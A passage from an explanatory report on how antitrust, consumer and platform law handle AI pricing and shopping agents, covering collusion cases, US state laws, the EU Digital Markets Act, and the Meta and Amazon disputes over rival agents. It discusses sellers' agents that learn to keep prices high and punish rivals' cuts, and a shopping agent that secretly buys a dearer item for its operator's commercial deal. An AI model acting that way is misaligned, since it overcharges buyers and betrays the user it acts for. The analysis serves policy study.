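It is less clear whether the company that made the agent shares the blame. In a case about the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent, an American appeals court called the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes", according to Ballard Spahr (2026). The court was interpreting a law against computer hacking, so its ruling doesn't settle who is liable for price-fixing. The same reasoning would suggest that the firm using a pricing agent is liable, rather than the agent's developer. It would also weaken Harrington's doubt that programs can agree to anything, because the firms using the programs would be the ones agreeing. A court would still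 have to decide whether a firm can agree to something that nobody there knew about.

### High prices without an agreement

Two sellers that reach 16 only by watching each other generally do not violate the Sherman Act or Article 101, the EU treaty's ban on cartels, because both laws require some form of agreement or contact. EU courts have long accepted that a firm may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do.

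A court that punished the sellers anyway would have to tell them what to charge or order them to ignore each other's reactions, an order Judge Breyer thought unworkable. The regret audit might solve part of this problem for software, but neither law requires low regret.

Britain's ban on cartels also depends on an agreement or concerted practice. But the CMA can open a market investigation, which examines how a market works and doesn't require anyone to have broken the law. This lets it deal with coordination without establishing whether the firms had a common understanding, or whether any understanding was tacit or explicit. The CMA can then order changes, including the sale of part of a business, but it can't fine firms for past conduct.

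In 2014 the authority's predecessor, the Competition Commission, used this power on the cement industry. It concluded that the three largest producers in Great Britain were coordinating, and it ordered one of them, Lafarge Tarmac, to sell a plant. It also restricted the publication of recent market data and stopped producers from sending every customer the same letter announcing a price rise. These last two restrictions were nearly the opposite of what the Danish authority had done when it published concrete prices.

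After a market investigation, the British authority could order the marketplace in the worked example to open offers in daily batches, hide each seller's discounts from the other, or charge a flat fee. Such an investigation is one way to impose market rules that an operator wouldn't choose.

An investigation can take 18 months or more, though. Over 18 months, the sellers' customers would pay about 263,000 extra, at 480 a day, and they would get none of it back. The firms may also have replaced their agents by the time the order arrives. The power suits a market where high prices have lasted for years better than one where programs settle on a new price every few weeks.

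### Shared pricing tools

American courts and legislatures have moved in different directions on pricing software that rivals share. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), hotel guests sued several Las Vegas hotels and Cendyn, a company whose software recommended room prices. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of their case.

Each hotel had its own licence and could reject the software's recommendations. On appeal, the guests no longer argued that the hotels had conspired with each other or that the software pooled their private data. They argued only that many competitors had bought the same tool and that prices had risen. The court held that the licences themselves did not restrain trade.

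The ruling gives little protection to a service accused, as RealPage was, of using rivals' private records and setting a floor under its recommendations. But it does protect two sellers that separately subscribe to a service, are free to ignore it, and both follow its advice to charge 16.

California passed AB 325 in October 2025, effective January 2026. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. A language model that reads rivals' prices and advises two shops could fit this definition. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing anyone into adopting the price it recommends, but using one isn't illegal in itself.

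The ban on coercion applies even without an agreement among competitors. A marketplace that recommends a price of 16 and lowers the search ranking of any seller that refuses might break the ban, depending on what courts count as coercion. If courts applied the ban this way, a hub would lose the punishment that makes a cartel stable. The ban has no effect if the marketplace only recommends 16 and both sellers accept.

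AB 325 also makes it easier to start a case under California's competition law. A plaintiff has to show that a conspiracy is plausible, but need not include facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. This may be important in cases about pricing agents, because prices alone rarely show why two programs charge the same amount, and a plaintiff usually can't obtain the programs, instructions and logs until a judge lets the case go ahead. But more innocent firms will have to pay for a defence.

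New York went further, but only for rents. Its law, also from October 2025, covers software that gathers rents or lease details from two or more landlords, processes them and recommends what to charge. A landlord that knowingly or recklessly sets rents by such recommendations breaks the law, even if it chose the software independently. The law applies whether or not the data were private, so it could cover arrangements that the RealPage settlement allows. It could also ban software that only forecasts demand well. RealPage soon challenged the law in court as a restriction on speech.

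At the federal level, Senator Amy Klobuchar proposed the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act in 2024 and again in 2025. The bill would presume an agreement when competitors share sensitive data through a pricing algorithm. The Justice Department has meanwhile relied on existing law and settlements, such as the one with RealPage.

Britain is trying to get insiders to report collusion through shared tools. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) now offers leniency to firms that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm. Leniency reduces or cancels the penalty for a firm that reports its own cartel. The CMA also offers informants rewards of up to £250,000.

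In the worked market, suppose that both sellers use such an algorithm to hold the price at 16, that each could face a fine of 20,000, and that a seller that reports first pays nothing. With a daily discount factor of 0.95, keeping the high price is worth 216 / 0.05 = 4,320 to each seller. If p is the chance that the other is about to report, a seller does better to report first when

p × 20,000 > (1 − p) × 4,320, which means p > 0.18.

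With leniency, modest distrust is therefore enough to break up the arrangement, even if the authority would never have found it on its own. Leniency doesn't have this effect when two firms' agents learned separately, because neither firm has an exchange of information to report.

### Self-preferencing and the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules for companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers for particular services. It presumes that a company qualifies if it is large enough and one of its services has many business users and at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. One rule forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own products above similar products from others. A designated marketplace, such as Amazon's, may not rank its own kettle, priced at 12, above an independent seller's identical kettle, priced at 10, because of who sells it.

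The Commission has begun to enforce this rule with fines. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million in two decisions, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026). One was for favouring its own services in search results, and the other was for limiting how developers in its app store can direct users to offers elsewhere.

An AI assistant could come under the Act, because the Commission can designate virtual assistants. Google is currently a gatekeeper for eight services (Search, Play, Maps, Android, Chrome, Shopping, YouTube and online advertising), but not for its assistant Gemini. The ban may apply to AI answers that Google shows within Search. It doesn't apply to a shopping assistant from a company that isn't a gatekeeper.

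The ban also does not cover an assistant that takes a payment of 3 from an independent seller and recommends that seller's offer at 16, because the assistant is not favouring a product of its own. The Act separately requires gatekeepers to rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions, which might limit some payments. But a place in the ranking that any seller can buy at auction would probably meet those conditions.

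Consumer law deals with secret payments more directly. EU rules prohibit hiding payments for a higher place in search results, and this ban could apply to an assistant's recommendations. Disclosed payments remain lawful. Disclosure protects human readers who are skeptical of advertising, but the buyers' agents in the ACES experiment were only slightly less likely to choose products marked as sponsored.

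So far the Commission has used the Act mainly to help rival assistants reach users. In July 2026 it specified which Android features Google must open to competing assistants. According to Macfarlanes, these include voice activation and permission to act in other apps, both of which Gemini already has. Google must also share anonymised search data with rivals, including AI services that can search the web. It has appealed both decisions and asked the court for temporary relief. More choice of assistants would make it easier for buyers to leave a disloyal one, but they would still have to notice the disloyalty.

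In its July 2026 opinion, France's Autorité de la concurrence recommends relying on existing law and using guidance and other non-binding measures before new rules. It says any new rules should come from the EU. It asks regulators to watch how agents select and rank offers, and whether people can in practice use an agent other than the one built into their device. It also wants users to be able to move their data to another agent without losing much. For agents' shopping protocols, it recommends open standards that no dominant company controls.

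This order of priorities is reasonable while French shops get under 5% of their traffic from agents, and most respondents to the consultation wanted stable rules. The advice on standards is the most urgent, because changing who controls a protocol will be much harder once thousands of merchants have built their systems around it. However, the opinion is not binding, and the companies with the most to gain from controlling a standard are the least likely to follow its advice.

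### Shutting out rival agents

An agent can't compare offers on a service that refuses to admit it. European and American authorities have approached this problem from opposite ends.

In October 2025 Meta changed its terms to bar other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's service for businesses, leaving only its own, Meta AI. In March 2026 it readmitted rivals for a fee. On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access while an investigation continues. The conduct infringed competition rules "at first sight", according to the Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026).

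The order is based on the ban on abusing a dominant position rather than on the Digital Markets Act, as Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* explains. It is only the second interim order under the EU's current enforcement rules, after one against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*. The Commission acted because assistants that lose access to so many users might never recover. It issued the order eight months after Meta changed its terms, which is fast compared with the seven years between Google introducing its Unified Pricing Rules and the ruling that it must end them.

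Ordering Meta to act before the investigation ends carries a risk of error, because if the investigation finds no abuse, Meta will have given rivals free access to WhatsApp for up to three years without good reason. Meta said it would appeal and complained that the order lets OpenAI and other large companies use for free a product that European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The full decision rejects Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified shutting them out and that its fee had restored real access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge, said in a speech that she hoped to decide the case within the three years (European Commission, 2026).

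The American dispute is over Amazon's attempt to keep a buyer's agent out of its store. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of covertly entering customers' accounts. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to block agents because they "don’t have eyeballs" to see its advertising, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

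A judge sided with Amazon in March 2026 and barred the assistant from the site, but the order never took effect because Perplexity appealed. The Ninth Circuit overturned it on 4 August, and its reasoning depended on how the assistant works. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes the process. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser window on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for the next step, which the user's computer carries out on Amazon's site. Because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, the court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the assistant's help.

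The court was also unpersuaded by the harm Amazon described, which included the possibility that the assistant would miss the best price or product. That would mainly harm the user. But the ruling was preliminary and covered only two computer-hacking laws. Cooley points out that an agent with more autonomy, or one whose servers contact the shop directly, might be treated differently, and that Amazon could still sue under its terms of service.

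The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place in September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December 2026, a federal judge dismissed part of that complaint but let the claims about iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Those claims may have survived because of how the mobile version connects to Amazon, the issue that decided the August ruling.

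Amazon can keep agents out without winning in court. In September 2026 it blocked Muse, Meta's shopping agent, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that customers who sent Muse to the site saw a notice that an unauthorised agent had broken Amazon's conditions of use. The Ninth Circuit had found only that two computer-hacking claims over one agent would probably fail, which did not give agents a right to enter.

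Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details, while Meta says that the agent can't see passwords. Security is a legitimate reason to refuse an agent, but an agent that ignores advertising and looks for lower prices elsewhere also threatens Amazon's income. One way to tell these motives apart is to see whether Amazon admits any independent agent that meets published security conditions.

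Requiring agents to identify themselves seems fair to sellers. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares software with human agents, who can be personally liable for a contract if they hide that they are acting for somebody else. Its example is bots that book and resell restaurant tables, leaving the restaurant with nobody to charge for a no-show. But a shop that recognises a buyer's agent can also block it or quote it a higher price. A duty to identify agents would therefore protect buyers better if shops also had to admit agents on published terms.

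### A duty of loyalty

A human agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty, which means acting for the principal's benefit and not secretly profiting from the job. Riedl and Desai give the example of a user who asks an AI agent to buy a product for under $500. The agent finds one at $425 and another at $450, and buys the second because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. The user gets a product within their limit and may never learn that they paid $25 more than they had to. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty.

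Software makes this kind of disloyalty easy to arrange. The rules OpenAI published for its models in February 2025 rank the platform's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. That order is useful for safety, but it also lets a developer's hidden preference for certain sellers override a user's request for the lowest price.

Riedl and Desai acknowledge that a program can't be fined or jailed as a human agent can. Lawmakers could instead place the duty on the company that runs the agent. Riedl and Desai put more weight on training agents to be loyal, and suggest that courts may treat companies favorably if they follow good practice voluntarily. eBay, for example, was spending nearly $20 million a year on trust and safety, including counterfeit detection, when it defeated a lawsuit by the jeweller Tiffany.

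The main objection to a legal duty is that companies could nullify it through their terms of service. A human principal can consent to an agent's conflict of interest, and users accept long terms without reading them. The law could instead require agents to get consent for each purchase, after showing the user the cheaper offer and the payment the agent would receive. Few people would knowingly pay 16 for something available for 10. Such a rule would probably end some free assistants, whose users would have to pay for a subscription or accept ordinary labelled advertising.

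Enforcement looks feasible because an investigator could run the same shopping requests with and without the operator's commercial instructions and compare what the agent buys, much as Maier and colleagues did with sponsored flights. The comparison would work even when the products differ and nobody can say for certain which is best.

A duty of loyalty would do nothing to stop collusion between sellers' agents, and might encourage it. A seller's loyal agent seeks the most profit that the law allows, and charging 16 because the rival does is generally lawful. Riedl and Desai make an exception to the duty only for illegal conduct.

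### Certification before trading

Another proposal would require an agent to pass a test before it may set prices or make purchases for others. EU financial rules already require investment firms to test their trading algorithms before using them. A certifying body for pricing agents could put each one in a simulated market, cut a rival's price and refuse a certificate if the agent punished the cut.

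The main objection to certification is that collusion depends on the whole market as well as the individual agent. Tran and Yu's small models, for example, learned to compete or to keep prices high depending on which partner they trained with. With 20 certified agents, a body would have to test 210 pairs and 1,540 groups of three, counting those that include the same agent more than once. Each owner would then add its own instructions, and most providers would release a new version within months.

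A certificate could also protect the colluders. A large company can afford repeated tests more easily than a new rival that plans to undercut its competitors, and such rivals are among the best protections against high prices. Firms might also cite their certificates when an authority questions their prices.

Certification would be more useful for simpler properties, such as whether an agent stays within its spending limit, keeps its principal's lowest price secret and records its decisions. For collusion, it makes more sense to require those records and audit agents after they trade. The loyalty proposal is the stronger of the two, because it concerns the relationship between one agent and one principal, which an investigator can test directly.

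### Harmful conduct that remains lawful

The table lists conduct that US and EU competition law generally permits, and how much it costs buyers in the worked market. Market investigations in Britain could lead to changes in some of these markets, but not to penalties for the firms' past prices.

| Conduct | Why it is generally lawful | Cost to buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' agents separately learn to charge 16 | The firms have no agreement or contact | 480 a day |
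| Sellers independently follow one service's advice to charge 16, based on public prices | Each seller is free to refuse, though New York restricts this for rents | 480 a day |
| An assistant openly takes payment from the seller at 16 and recommends its offer | The payment is disclosed and the product isn't the assistant's own | 6 per unit |
| A shop that isn't dominant shuts out buyers' agents | It has no general duty to admit them | Whatever the agents would have saved |

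None of the four requires a secret, so better detection would not by itself make any of them illegal.
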